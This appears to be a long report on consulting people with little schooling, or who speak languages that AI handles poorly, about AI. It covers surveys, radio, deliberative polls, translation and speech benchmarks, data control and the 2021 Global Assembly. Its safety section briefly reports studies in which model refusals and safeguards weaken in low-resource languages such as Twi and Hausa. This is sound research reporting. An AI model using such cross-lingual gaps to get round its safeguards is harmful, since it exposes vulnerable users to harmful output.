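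According to UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* (2024), 9,321 respondents, about one in eight, had never gone to school, and 1,241 of those were women over 60. GeoPoll found them by setting quotas for age, gender and education. For most countries, analysts at the University of Oxford published national results only if each of 32 groups, such as women over 60 who had never attended school, had roughly enough people in it. In 13 countries, interviewers who were short of people in a group could ask whoever answered to pass the phone to someone in the household who belonged to it. This includes people with no phone of their own, but the owner decides whether to hand it over and may well stay and listen.

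Answers varied somewhat with schooling. Among people who had never attended school, 77% wanted countries to work together on climate change despite their other disputes, compared with 88% of those who had continued beyond secondary school. A survey of only educated people would have overstated the agreement.

GeoPoll made 1.9 million calls to get 73,765 interviews, about 26 calls for each, and UNDP gives response rates from 1.0% in Mexico to 26.9% in the Comoros. The rate in Ghana was 4.3%, and 35% of the interviews there were with people whom a pollster had already selected for an earlier survey. Weighting by age, gender and schooling cannot correct for whatever else made people answer and stay on the line. The survey also left out anyone without access to a phone. Phone surveys avoid travel costs, but the hours of unsuccessful calls still cost money.

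### Recorded questions and AI interviewers

In a recorded-voice survey, a computer dials a number and plays the questions, and the respondent presses a key or speaks her answer. Once the questions are recorded, each extra call costs little more than airtime. If she answers by pressing keys, someone nearby hears at most a beep. But automated calls usually get a lower response than live interviewers do, because hanging up on a recording is easy and nobody is there to explain a confusing question. Even a very large sample may therefore be made up of unusually patient people.

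Neil Patel and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 with 45 people in rural Gujarat, India, and found that those who used a keypad completed more of their tasks than those who used speech. The difference was especially clear among people with less than eight years of schooling. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, though much less in some languages than in others.

A language model with a synthetic voice can also conduct the interview. It can repeat a question, simplify it and ask for reasons, which would provide some of the advantages of a home visit at a cost closer to that of a recording. When the survey is about AI, though, the interviewer is an example of the technology being discussed. People may be polite about it, as they were in Bangalore, and those with no other experience of AI will judge the technology by how well that one call went. A survey team could measure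 the effect by randomly assigning half the sample to human interviewers who ask the same questions.

### Radio programmes

Africa's Voices, a foundation in Nairobi, uses radio to start a conversation and mobile phones to collect the replies. *Media and Digital Technologies for Mixed Methods Research in Public Health Emergencies* (Riha, Abreu Lopes and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in Somalia after the cholera outbreak of 2017. For five weeks, ten stations broadcast a half-hour programme every Friday. They announced a question in advance, invited listeners to text answers free of charge, and read some out. Each answer triggered further texts asking the sender's age and sex and where they lived.

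The project received 12,005 messages from 6,688 people. Two Somali speakers independently sorted a sample of the replies into themes to check that they agreed, and the team then looked for differences between groups. Rural people's odds of blaming cholera risk on a lack of clean water were about six times those of urban people, although the margin of error ran from 1.6 to 24 times. Some listeners gave reasons that a questionnaire with a fixed list of answers might have left out, writing that their community was safe because its people were close to God or because the hot season was over.

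This method's weakness is that people choose whether to reply. Among the Somali participants who gave these details, 56% were men and 79% lived in towns. Texting also excludes people who cannot read, as Riha and colleagues acknowledge. *Interactive media audiences in Africa* (Lopes, Mudhai and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2013 household survey of one urban and one rural constituency in each of Kenya and Zambia. It found that three to four times as many men as women had ever taken part in a radio or television show that invited replies. In rural Zambia, 63% of men and 47% of women had ever used a mobile phone. Among the rural Zambian phone users who did not text, about a third said this was because they could not read or handle numbers.

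In the survey, calling in was more common than texting, especially in the countryside, and people said that cost and the expectation of not getting through put them off. Phones have spread since 2013, but these findings still suggest that a station should accept free voice messages if it wants to hear from people who cannot read. *89.1 FM* describes a system built for this purpose, which records women's spoken comments and sends them to their community radio station.

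Producers can also influence who replies. In a project with UNICEF in Somalia, Africa's Voices made sure at least half of the messages read on air came from women. The Communication Initiative reports that 44% of the more than 8,400 people who replied were women. In Kenya, Africa's Voices suspected that language, low literacy and a lack of radios and phones were keeping people from taking part, so it brought 105 people together in listening groups to hear the programmes. Even with these measures, radio is better for finding out what opinions exist than how many people hold them.

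### Beans, pictures and role play

A scale from 0 to 10 can be as big an obstacle as a written page. In rural Malawi, Adeline Delavande and Hans-Peter Kohler asked people to put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely something was. They reported in 2009 that the answers mostly made sense. For example, nearly everyone gave a trip to the market within two weeks at least as many beans as a trip within two days. An interviewer could use the same method to ask how far someone would trust a nurse, a traditional healer or a talking machine to explain a child's fever.

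Picture cards let people point to an answer, which also hides the answer from relatives who can hear but cannot see the card. But the drawings can mislead. A metal robot may remind people of a film, and a white coat makes any adviser look competent. The easiest check is to show the cards to a few people beforehand and ask what they see.

In role play, a facilitator can act as an AI assistant while villagers question it and object to its answers. The Brazilian director Augusto Boal developed a form of this in which actors perform a scene that ends badly, and audience members stop it, take over a part and try something else. As a city councillor in Rio de Janeiro in the 1990s, he used such scenes to find proposals for legislation, 13 of which became law. Role play needs almost no equipment, but it takes a skilled facilitator several hours to hear from a few dozen people, and confident people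 are the most likely to go on stage.

### Deliberative polls in Uganda and Ghana

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, brings them together to discuss the subject and question experts, and then surveys them again. The Ugandan interviews were part of two such polls, in Bududa and Butaleja, where floods and landslides often force people to move. The organizers showed the briefings as videos and conducted both surveys aloud, so people could take part without reading. About one in ten participants had never been to school, and more than half had only primary education.

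Almost everyone interviewed stayed for both days, 201 of 210 people in Bududa and 217 of 232 in Butaleja. Local leaders supported the meetings, the subject mattered to everyone, and the organizers paid transport costs and about $7 a day. The daily payments for all 418 people came to roughly $5,900, probably a small part of the total cost, which also included staff, videos and moderators.

Participants rated 36 proposals before and after the discussions. In Butaleja, the share who thought it important to send disaster warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues think support for text messages fell because people had considered how often they could not charge a phone or get a signal. An ordinary survey would have found majority support for text warnings, which many participants came to doubt within two days.

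The same method worked in Tamale, a city in northern Ghana, in January 2015. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that 208 of 243 people interviewed attended two days of meetings on water, sanitation and food. They watched a fifteen-minute video each morning and split into 15 groups, each with a moderator who spoke the local language. Average scores on five factual multiple-choice questions rose from 25%, which is close to guessing, to 37.5%, so people still got most answers wrong.

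Ratings rose for 39 of Tamale's 40 proposals. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether people were persuaded or wanted to please their hosts. A trade-off question was more informative because nobody could agree with both options. People were asked whether farms should grow as many vegetables as possible, even with waste water from toilets, or use only clean water and grow fewer. They moved further towards clean water.

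In a group where some people cannot read, those who can might dominate. If men had dominated, the groups' average ratings should usually have moved towards the men's starting position. They did so in only 21% and 25% of cases in Uganda and 43% in Tamale. Ratings moved towards the starting position of the more educated in 24% and 42% of cases in Uganda and 54% in Tamale. A respected elder could still have swayed his own group without this being visible in the averages. In an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, Macartan Humphreys and colleagues found that discussion leaders had a very strong influence on the results. Participants in that experiment were volunteers, and leaders were free to argue for their own views, whereas the moderators in Uganda and Ghana had instructions not to.

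An organizer can test whether a facilitator's affiliation affects a consultation meeting by assigning facilitators at random. The International Growth Centre's *Representative outcomes through citizen consultative meetings* describes 188 meetings in Kampala for which researchers randomly chose a facilitator from the city authority or from outside. An AI company could do the same with its own staff and independent facilitators.

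### The North Bank assembly

In October 2025, 30 people in the North Bank Region of The Gambia met for several days in a citizens' assembly on climate and land. The organizers randomly selected villages, then people within them, to form a pool of 210. Software selected the final 30 to match the region by age, sex and district. Members worked in Wolof and Mandinka, mapped their communities and drew "problem trees", diagrams that trace a problem to its causes and effects (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026, *Deliberative democracy in Africa*).

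Dampha, Sawaneh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the assembly's 30 members afterwards for *North Bank Region Citizens’ Assembly Evaluation Report*, and all of them called the selection very fair and the facilitation completely neutral. This is weak evidence, because people who have just been hosted for a week seldom complain. Observers were more critical, noting that the venue had no ramps, that there was no sign-language interpreter, and that there was little written material in local languages. The evaluation's table of members shows age, sex, district and marital status but not schooling, so it is unclear how far the assembly reached people who cannot read.

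Thirty people are too few to estimate a region's opinion, and few people outside the meetings had heard of this consultation. But the participants had time to ask why a problem existed and to propose who should deal with it. The evaluators recommend spreading the results through local radio and community meetings, which would also let people who did not attend reply.

### Explaining AI without giving away the answer

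In early 2025 Pew surveyed people in 25 countries about AI, interviewing them face to face in some countries, including Kenya and India. Only 12% of adults in Kenya and 14% in India had heard a lot about it, compared with about half in the United States. Awareness has surely grown since, but probably least among people who are offline.

An interviewer cannot rely on people to say they have no opinion. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the Americans they surveyed gave a view on the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. So the interviewer has to explain AI before asking about it, and any explanation needs an example. People who have just heard about a machine that spots tuberculosis will probably feel differently about AI from people who have heard about one that helps the police follow them.

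A survey team can at least measure how much the explanation affects the answers. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the sample hears the example about tuberculosis and the other half hears the one about the police. If 70% of the first half and 45% of the second would let a machine advise them about a sick child, the choice of example has shifted the result by 25 points, and the team should report both figures. If the results are 60% and 57%, the team can be more confident that people have a view of their own.

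Longer meetings give people time to hear both sides, but they also give the organizers more chances to steer the discussion. Chen (2021) checked the Tamale poll by analysing its briefing video and thousands of contributions to the discussions, and found that they represented a broad range of expertise and interests. An AI company that consults people about its product should publish its briefings and, with the participants' permission, its recordings, so that outsiders can run the same check.

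Even after a balanced briefing on AI, people depend more on the experts than participants in Uganda and Ghana did. Those participants had lived with floods and dirty water all their lives and could compare what the experts said with what they knew. One remedy is to let people try the technology before they discuss it. For example, farmers could ask an AI system aloud when to plant millet, and would notice if it was wrong.

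African organizers of citizens' assemblies told MacDonald-Nelson and Terry that the term "climate change" can put people off until someone connects it to things they have experienced. The term "artificial intelligence" is likely to be more off-putting.

### From "your values" to a girl with a question

"Should AI respect your values?" is a poor question in any language. Almost everyone will say yes, and the developer still won't know which values they mean or what to do when a mother and daughter disagree. For the farmer in northern Ghana, an interviewer might say this instead:

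> "A company has made a machine that talks on the phone in your language. You ask it something and it answers, but there is no person on the other end, and sometimes it is wrong. Your neighbour's daughter is sixteen. She asks it how to avoid getting pregnant. Should the machine explain it to her, tell her to ask her mother or a nurse, or refuse to talk about it?"

The farmer can answer this without having heard of AI, and she has to choose an answer rather than simply agree. Three picture cards would help her remember the choices. The interviewer should vary the order of the cards, since people who hear a list tend to favour the last item. Before the survey, the team should ask a few people to retell the story in their own words, which quickly shows whether they thought the machine was a person. The team can then change one detail at a time. If the farmer's answer changes when the girl is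 married, or when a boy asks, the developer learns what her answer depends on.

Because the story is so specific, she may be judging the neighbour's daughter more than the system, and her answer about contraception is weak evidence of what she wants the system to tell a man who has stopped praying. Covering religion, money, illness and politics would take a dozen such stories, more than most people will sit through, so different people would have to hear different ones.

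The person who writes the stories also chooses which conflicts they raise. The farmer may care less about what the machine tells a teenager than about who owns it, who listens to the calls, or whether the clinic will dismiss its nurse once everyone has a machine to ask. The interviewer should also ask her an open question, such as what a machine like this should never do, and record the answer in her own words.

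## What does it take to hear speakers of languages that AI handles poorly?

Suppose a farmer in northern Ghana tells an interviewer in Dagbani what an AI system should never do. Before a developer in California can read her answer, someone has to transcribe and translate it. AI systems do both well in Spanish, but much worse in most languages with little digital text. A model trained on hardly any writing in those languages has little information about what their speakers think, and it also garbles their answers when someone asks them.

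### Why some languages have so little text

A language can have many speakers and still make up very little of the text used to train AI. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares 30 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English accounts for 41% of the pages. Tagalog, with roughly 80 million speakers, accounts for 0.010%, less than the 0.038% for Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers. Filipinos do much of their online writing in English, so some of their opinions still reach the models, but presumably not those of people who write only in Tagalog.

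Governments also affect how much text a language has. *Where Are We?* (2025) argues that national language policies in Africa determine how much data each language has, and therefore how well models perform in it. A language that schools, courts and ministries do not use will have few textbooks, judgments or official notices. Maltese shows how much official use can help. It has about the same share of Common Crawl as Kinyarwanda, which has some 25 times as many speakers, but models translate Maltese far better than that share would predict. Burkert and colleagues link this better performance to Maltese's status as an official EU language, which gives it a large supply of professionally translated documents.

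The text that does exist may reveal little about what speakers think. In many smaller languages, much of it is Bible translations and Wikipedia articles, and in Uyghur, much of it comes from state media.

### Understanding and translation

The best models have nearly closed the gap on some tasks. For Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, professional translators put the same test questions into 12 Southeast Asian languages, eight of them low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. These are the October 2026 results for four of the models, with 100 as the maximum:

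| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Questions about a passage, English | Questions about a passage, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

For consultation, the questions about a passage matter more than the maths, because an AI system that summarizes interviews has to find what a person said. The last row matters too, because a refugee organization that wants to keep people's answers on its own computer may only be able to run a small model. Qwen2.5 7B dates from 2024, so newer small models may do better.

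The gap is wider for African languages, though this was measured on an older model. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks. GPT-4.1, from 2025, averaged 81 in English and 67 across 14 African languages. In those languages, it was almost as good as in English at recognizing what a user wanted (84 versus 88) but much worse at maths (60 versus 82).

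AI translation quality closely tracks how much text a language has on the web. In M-GATE, a model translates English sentences into another language and back, and three other models judge how much of the meaning survived. On the harder half of the sentences, the 53 models tested averaged 0.88 out of 1 for German, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of the web text in Common Crawl was 0.86. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a similar drop when text passes through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on series of high-resource languages and 79.4 on series of low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

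These gaps are shrinking quickly. The average M-GATE score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 for models released in 2024 to 0.51 for those released by mid-2026, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The meaning that still gets lost is mostly implied rather than stated. If the farmer says "we have managed without such a machine", she may be politely refusing it, but a translation could turn her refusal into a remark about the past.

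### Speech recognition

People who cannot read have to speak to an AI system, so errors can enter when their speech is transcribed, before anything is translated. Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 publicly available models on 39 African languages. In November 2026, even the best of them typically had a word error rate of about one third.

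*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, May 2026) reports error rates for unscripted speech from sources such as podcasts and interviews. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32% across 14 African languages, while leading systems often score under 5% on standard English tests. Its error rate was 8% in Swahili, 46% in Akan, the most widely spoken language in Ghana, and 73% in a small sample of Fulani. The benchmark does not include Dagbani. Sahara-v2, a smaller system built for African languages, averaged 24%. All three researchers work for the company that makes Sahara-v2, but the result is plausible because the general models lack local recordings.

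Word error rates can make a transcript look worse than it is. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, found that speech recognition models had a word error rate of 79% in Yoruba, but got only 31% of the characters and 15% of the underlying sound features wrong. Many of the mistakes were in tone, which alone distinguishes the Yoruba words for husband, hoe and vehicle. A Yoruba speaker reading the transcript could often guess the right word, but a program counting answers might not. For Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language missing from the models' training data, nearly every word was wrong.

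A survey team should keep the recordings, with people's permission, and have speakers of the language check a random sample of the transcripts. If the team keeps only the English summary, nobody can correct it later.

### Safety

The nineteen-year-old who asks whether she can refuse a husband may also get less protection if she asks in her own language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), researchers reported in 2024 that a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get it. Developers now offer safety filters in over 100 languages, but train them largely on machine translations of English examples.

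More recent evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of activity inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. When the researchers made harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most cases. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI safety bodies, found a smaller gap in what models write. It tested two older open models in English and nine other languages, and safeguards in those nine came within about 10 to 15% of English.

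The two findings may be compatible. A model can lack the English refusal signal and still not give a harmful answer, for instance because it did not understand the request. In the joint test, gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Such answers may keep someone from getting instructions for a crime, but they also leave a woman without help when she is trying to avoid a forced marriage.

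### Fluency is not agreement

A model can write fluently in a language and still give wrong answers in it. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Accuracy was 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but the writing remained fluent, so a reader would have had little warning of the errors.

Even a model that handles a language perfectly may not reflect its speakers' values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three Google models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine how a group of people would respond to a topic, without naming a country, so the language was the only clue. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers then compared the levels of support in these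 replies with those in the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. A score of 1 would mean that a model ranked the topics from most to least popular exactly as the population did.

The highest scores were only around 0.4. Among the Google models, better language skills were associated with a better match in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, with no clear link in Danish or Portuguese and a negative one in Dutch. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion when they answered in Dutch. The consistency of a model's answers predicted the match better than its language skills did. The models are now old and none of the four languages is low-resource, but the results show that a developer cannot assume improving a model's language skills will also fix its values.

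Prompting in the local language helps in some cases. Liu and colleagues asked eight models the same World Values Survey questions in English and in the main language of each of ten countries. They tested each model with no further instructions, with an instruction to answer as someone from that country, and with that instruction plus five examples of real answers. The local language improved the match with real answers in over 82% of the 240 comparisons. For China, the average score without further instructions rose from 0.81 to 0.84. But the gain almost disappeared when GPT-5, the newest model tested, was told which country to represent. It scored 0.895 in English and 0.898 in Chinese.

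The eight languages in that experiment, which include Spanish, Japanese and Russian, all have plenty of text, because the researchers needed languages that the models support. The results are weak evidence of what would happen in Dagbani or Rohingya. A model that handles a language badly may do worse when prompted in it, as the Llama 3 models did in Arabic.

### When a translated question looks right

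Asking real people avoids the problem of simulated values, but only if the question means the same thing to everyone. Suppose a survey asks, "How important is it that decisions about AI are made democratically?" A translator preparing the Wolof version for Senegal could use the obvious word, *demokaraasi*, which Wolof speakers borrowed from French.

The political scientist Frederic Schaffer studied how people used this word in the 1990s. His book *Democracy in Translation* (1998) reports that many Wolof speakers, especially those with little schooling, used it to mean agreement, solidarity and even-handed treatment. Elections were at most part of what they meant. A woman in a village might therefore say that democratic decisions about AI are very important, meaning that the company should treat every family alike and not set neighbours against each other. The developer would read her answer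 as support for voting on those decisions.

Survey teams often check a translated question by back-translation, in which a second translator puts it back into the original language without seeing the original wording. Here the second translator would turn *demokaraasi* into "democratically", and the two English questions would match word for word. The check fails because both translators know French or English and connect the word with its European meaning. A more careful translator might have written "by people choosing together", but this would look like a mistake because the back-translation would not match the original.

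Using AI for the check adds another risk. A model translating in both directions can make an error on the way out and cancel it on the way back, as Burkert and colleagues note. Back-translation is still useful for catching plain mistakes, since its results tend to agree with human ratings of translation quality. But a model may also be poor at proofreading. Most of the models that Burkert and colleagues tested did no better than chance at spotting grammatical errors in sentences that linguists had chosen to be difficult, though several did well on ordinary sentences.

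The team is more likely to find the problem by trying the question out on a few Wolof speakers, as with the story about the neighbour's daughter. It could then replace the abstract word with a description of the choices: people vote, elders and officials discuss the matter until they agree, or the company decides but must treat everyone the same. The government testers similarly concluded about their own work that literal translation is not enough and that questions need adapting to each language and culture.

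### Who controls the data

Speakers have organized some of the most promising efforts to fill these gaps. Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of African language researchers that began in 2019. In its early translation projects, speakers with no training in computer science collected text, judged the models' output and became co-authors of the research. Masakhane has generally published its data openly, sometimes barring commercial use, so that researchers across Africa can build on it.

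Azime and colleagues, who belong to the network, used web text, test results, speaker numbers and national AI policies to decide which African languages to add to AI safety tests next. They ranked 58 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages and put the rest in the lowest category. This is a sensible way to make quick progress, but it favours languages that already have some resources. Counting national policy may also lower a minority language's priority because its government has ignored AI.

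Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to several tribes in the far north of New Zealand, keeps tighter control of its data. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for it in ten days, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition. It has refused to sell them to outside companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which Te Hiku looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from and does not claim to own it. Anyone who wants access must ask, respect Māori values, use the data only in ways the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori.

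The Nwulite Obodo licence, which Chijioke Okorie and colleagues at the University of Pretoria helped to develop, is a middle course. It lets people in developing countries use African data freely but requires users elsewhere to give something back.

The argument for open data is that the systems most people use will keep handling these speakers' languages poorly unless their developers can train on those languages. If only a local organization has good Dagbani speech recognition, a global survey or a hospital's chatbot will keep mistranscribing Dagbani. Openness also lets poorer communities share costs, which matters because outsiders pay for much of this work. The Gates Foundation, for example, funded one of the main speech collections in AfriVox-v2, and Google funded another.

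Supporters of community control over recordings reply that a company can take them, sell a product back to the community and leave local developers with no market. Police can also use speech technology to listen to people who were previously hard to monitor. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the Chinese company iFlytek had supplied police in Xinjiang with systems for collecting voice patterns. The company has also developed speech recognition for Uyghur. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates applicants' dialects from recordings to check whether they come from where they say they do. More recordings of a dialect would make such a tool more accurate, which could help truthful applicants but expose those who lied out of fear.

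Licences provide limited protection against this. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, and staff at Te Hiku objected that Māori had not agreed to it. A government can also record its own citizens without seeking a licence. Communities still have reason not to give everything away, since a licence can restrain companies and universities that care about their reputation or fear a lawsuit.

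The danger also depends on the kind of data. A translated health leaflet reveals nothing about any speaker, while a voice recording can identify one and may contain her opinions. A community could publish the leaflets and share the recordings only for agreed purposes, such as transcribing a consultation. Te Hiku can make that decision with some authority because it answers to the tribes it belongs to. The Rohingya have no comparable institution, so a company or aid agency that collects their speech would have to set up a group of speakers who could refuse a use, including one the company or agency proposed.

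## What did the global citizens' assemblies of 2021 and 2026 show?

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first citizens' assembly to take its members from the whole world. A citizens' assembly is a group that learns about a question, discusses it and makes recommendations. Organisers choose its members by sortition, a lottery that often has quotas so that the group resembles the population. In October 2021, the Global Assembly's 100 members began meeting on Zoom to discuss what humanity should do about climate change. They lived in 49 countries and territories, about two thirds of them needed an interpreter, and about a third had left school before the age of twelve or never gone. The coalition of civil society groups that organised the assembly had to deal with distance, illiteracy, repression and language barriers, as the organisers of a global assembly on AI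 would.

### Two lotteries

In mid-2021 a computer program picked 100 points on a world map. Crowded areas were more likely to get a point, and a cap limited how many populous countries could get. India and China received 18 each, which matches their combined 36% of the world's people. The points fell in 49 countries and territories that hold about 78% of the world's population, based on figures in the main evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023). Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, with roughly 100 million people or more each, got no points, which can easily happen with only 100.

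Near each point, the organisers looked for a local organisation, called a community host, to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. The pool came to 675 people, so some hosts must have found more than six. A second lottery then picked one candidate from each place so that the group matched the world's population as closely as possible on several characteristics.

| Characteristic | Target (%) | Members (%) |
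|---|---|---|
| Female | 49.6 | 50 |
| Male | 50.4 | 49 |
| Other or non-binary | no target | 1 |
| Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| 25 to 39 | 30.1 | 31 |
| 40 to 59 | 31.1 | 32 |
| 60 or over | 18.1 | 17 |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Left school at 12 to 19 | 51.5 | 47 |
| Left school at 20 or over | 16.0 | 21 |
| Climate change is a global crisis | 58.9 | 60 |
| It is not | 33.1 | 32 |
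| Don't know | 8.0 | 8 |

The assembly was furthest from its targets on schooling, with 21 members in the most educated group instead of 16. The least educated group combines people who never went to school with people who left before they were twelve. Someone with five years of primary school may read quite well, so the table cannot show whether the assembly had a proportionate number of people who cannot read.

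The assembly took its target mix of opinions from UNDP data. If the data came from UNDP's 2021 climate survey, which recruited people through mobile games, the assembly's mix reflected the opinions of people who were online.

### How hosts found candidates

Hosts were supposed to knock on doors and approach people in the street. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* explains that this method does not favour people with mobile phones or formal addresses. Candidates also had to be at least two degrees of separation from the host, which would rule out the host's own friends.

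Many hosts could not do this. Covid lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, and some hosts worked far from the point they were meant to cover. In authoritarian countries, hosts struggled to approach strangers about a political event. A host in a large Latin American city thought it too dangerous to recruit strangers, who might be criminals, and said candidates had to come from people "who are in your life". Some hosts therefore turned to friends, colleagues and the relatives of acquaintances. One member knew the host from a language course, and others had worked with their hosts in civil society organizations.

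The second lottery could not correct for this, because it could choose only from the people the hosts had found. It could balance men and women, but if all the candidates in a town had friends in a charity, the member chosen from them would too. Curato and colleagues suggest that in close-knit communities a host will know everyone anyway, and that organisers may have to accept this. That seems right about villages, but a host who knows every family can still draw six names at random.

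The first lottery placed no points in Haiti, Puerto Rico, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change has hit hardest. It placed one in the Dominican Republic, which shares an island with Haiti and has about as many people. A lottery weighted by population gives everyone a roughly equal chance, which fits the simplest form of the all-affected principle but not Mark Warren's version, in which people with more at stake have a stronger claim to influence.

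### Sixty-eight hours on Zoom

Members met 20 times between 7 October and 18 December, for 68 hours in all, and 98 of the 100 stayed to the end, according to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker.

Pairing each member with a host was probably the assembly's best idea, because it let people take part who would never have joined an online meeting on their own. Hosts lent tablets, kept their offices open late for people with no internet at home, explained the reading material and arranged interpreters. One bought a member a T-shirt and jeans so that he would feel comfortable on camera. A woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to join her host and interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

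It also made members depend heavily on one host organization, which might have recruited them, interpreted for them and handed them their money. Each member was due $600, or just under $9 per hour of meetings, not counting travel and preparation. Curato and colleagues found isolated cases in which a member was not paid or a host failed to pass on money for equipment. Sanctions and weak banking links delayed some transfers, and the organizers promised that everyone would be paid. But members had no independent body to complain to, and a member who spoke no English might have had to complain through the host.

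English was the working language, though members spoke at least thirteen languages between them. A member would talk for several minutes and the interpreter would reduce it to a sentence, leaving out the stories. Some interpreters added their own opinions. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that a man interpreting for a Hindi-speaking woman was saying things she had not said, which group members who didn't understand Hindi could not have known.

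Members often treated the sessions as lessons. They called the facilitator a teacher, repeated the information booklet in slightly different words, and looked to experts, who mostly appeared in recorded videos, for the right answer. One member from Central Africa trusted only the experts and the facilitator, and said that nothing from the rest of the group could be accepted. This was partly what members wanted, since they had joined to learn about climate change. But a developer who consults people about AI already knows what the experts think and is asking for people's own views. A fisherman in Indonesia may not give his if he believes he is being tested.

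### Different backgrounds, similar opinions

The evaluation mainly found that members differed much more in background than in what they said. Curato and colleagues sorted statements from the group discussions into types of argument that researchers had already identified in public debate about climate change. The most common arguments were that new technology or better regulation could solve the problem within the present economic system. One member, for example, hoped that more "new energy vehicles" would cut fuel use. Many members also argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and owed something to poor ones.

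Members seldom discussed how to adapt to a hotter climate, although many had lived through floods or droughts. Nobody in the discussions examined blamed capitalism itself for climate change. Nobody denied climate change either, although 32 members had told recruiters that it was not a global crisis and another 8 had said they did not know.

Perhaps few of the 32 were deniers to begin with. A person can doubt that climate change is a "global crisis" because she thinks poverty is more urgent, or because nobody has ever discussed the subject with her. Several members told the evaluators they had known little about it. If 32% of members had been deniers, spread at random over groups of five, roughly six in seven groups would have included at least one, and it would be surprising if none of them ever said so.

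Recruitment may have excluded others. Hosts were told to find four people who considered climate change an emergency and two who did not, and some had trouble finding the two. The people they found may have been friends who were willing to help. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax is also unlikely to spend 68 hours on it, even for $600.

Some members disagreed but kept quiet. One from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but didn't, to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. The rules also encouraged agreement. The question for the assembly was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", which presupposes that there is a crisis. Members' own conversation principles, which they started drafting at the first session, committed them to "a common goal" of looking after the planet, so it would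 have been awkward for anyone to argue afterward that the planet was fine.

The experts' influence explains the lack of criticism of capitalism better than it explains the lack of denial. The committee that advised on the learning materials decided to concentrate on what could be done within five years, so it set aside degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink, in favour of milder topics such as overconsumption. Arguments that were rare in the committee's minutes were also rare among the members, which fits the idea that members took their views from the materials. But members could have picked up those views elsewhere, because many governments and newspapers make the same arguments as the materials.

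Some sceptics may also have changed their minds, or the evaluators may have missed them. The evaluators read only a sample of the transcripts, mostly from the second stage, which dealt with fairness and came after a week of lessons on the science. A sceptic who spoke up in the first week and then gave in would probably not appear in that sample.

Denial was probably missing mostly because of how the recruitment question was worded. The coal plant story is more worrying because it shows a real disagreement that was never recorded. The organisers surveyed members six times, so they may be able to check whether members' written answers differed from what they said in the group.

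The evaluators had ties to the assembly. Their lead author, Nicole Curato, had chaired one of its advisory committees, another author had taken notes in the sessions, and the University of Canberra centre that led the work was a founding partner. The Global Assembly nevertheless calls the evaluation external. Someone filed a misconduct complaint about Curato's two roles, but an independent preliminary assessment found no case to answer, and the Australian Research Council upheld that decision. Members of the team also wrote later academic chapters, such as Sanchez and Sari's in *The Global Climate Assembly*.

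These ties give more reason to doubt the praise than the criticism, and the report contains plenty of criticism. Its evidence is also limited, because the team interviewed only 13 members and deliberately chose people in difficult circumstances. In the surveys, 97% of respondents called the experience very or quite valuable, but the questionnaires were in English, and about 60% of members relied on translations by their hosts, organizations that had helped to run the assembly.

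### The COP26 climate talks

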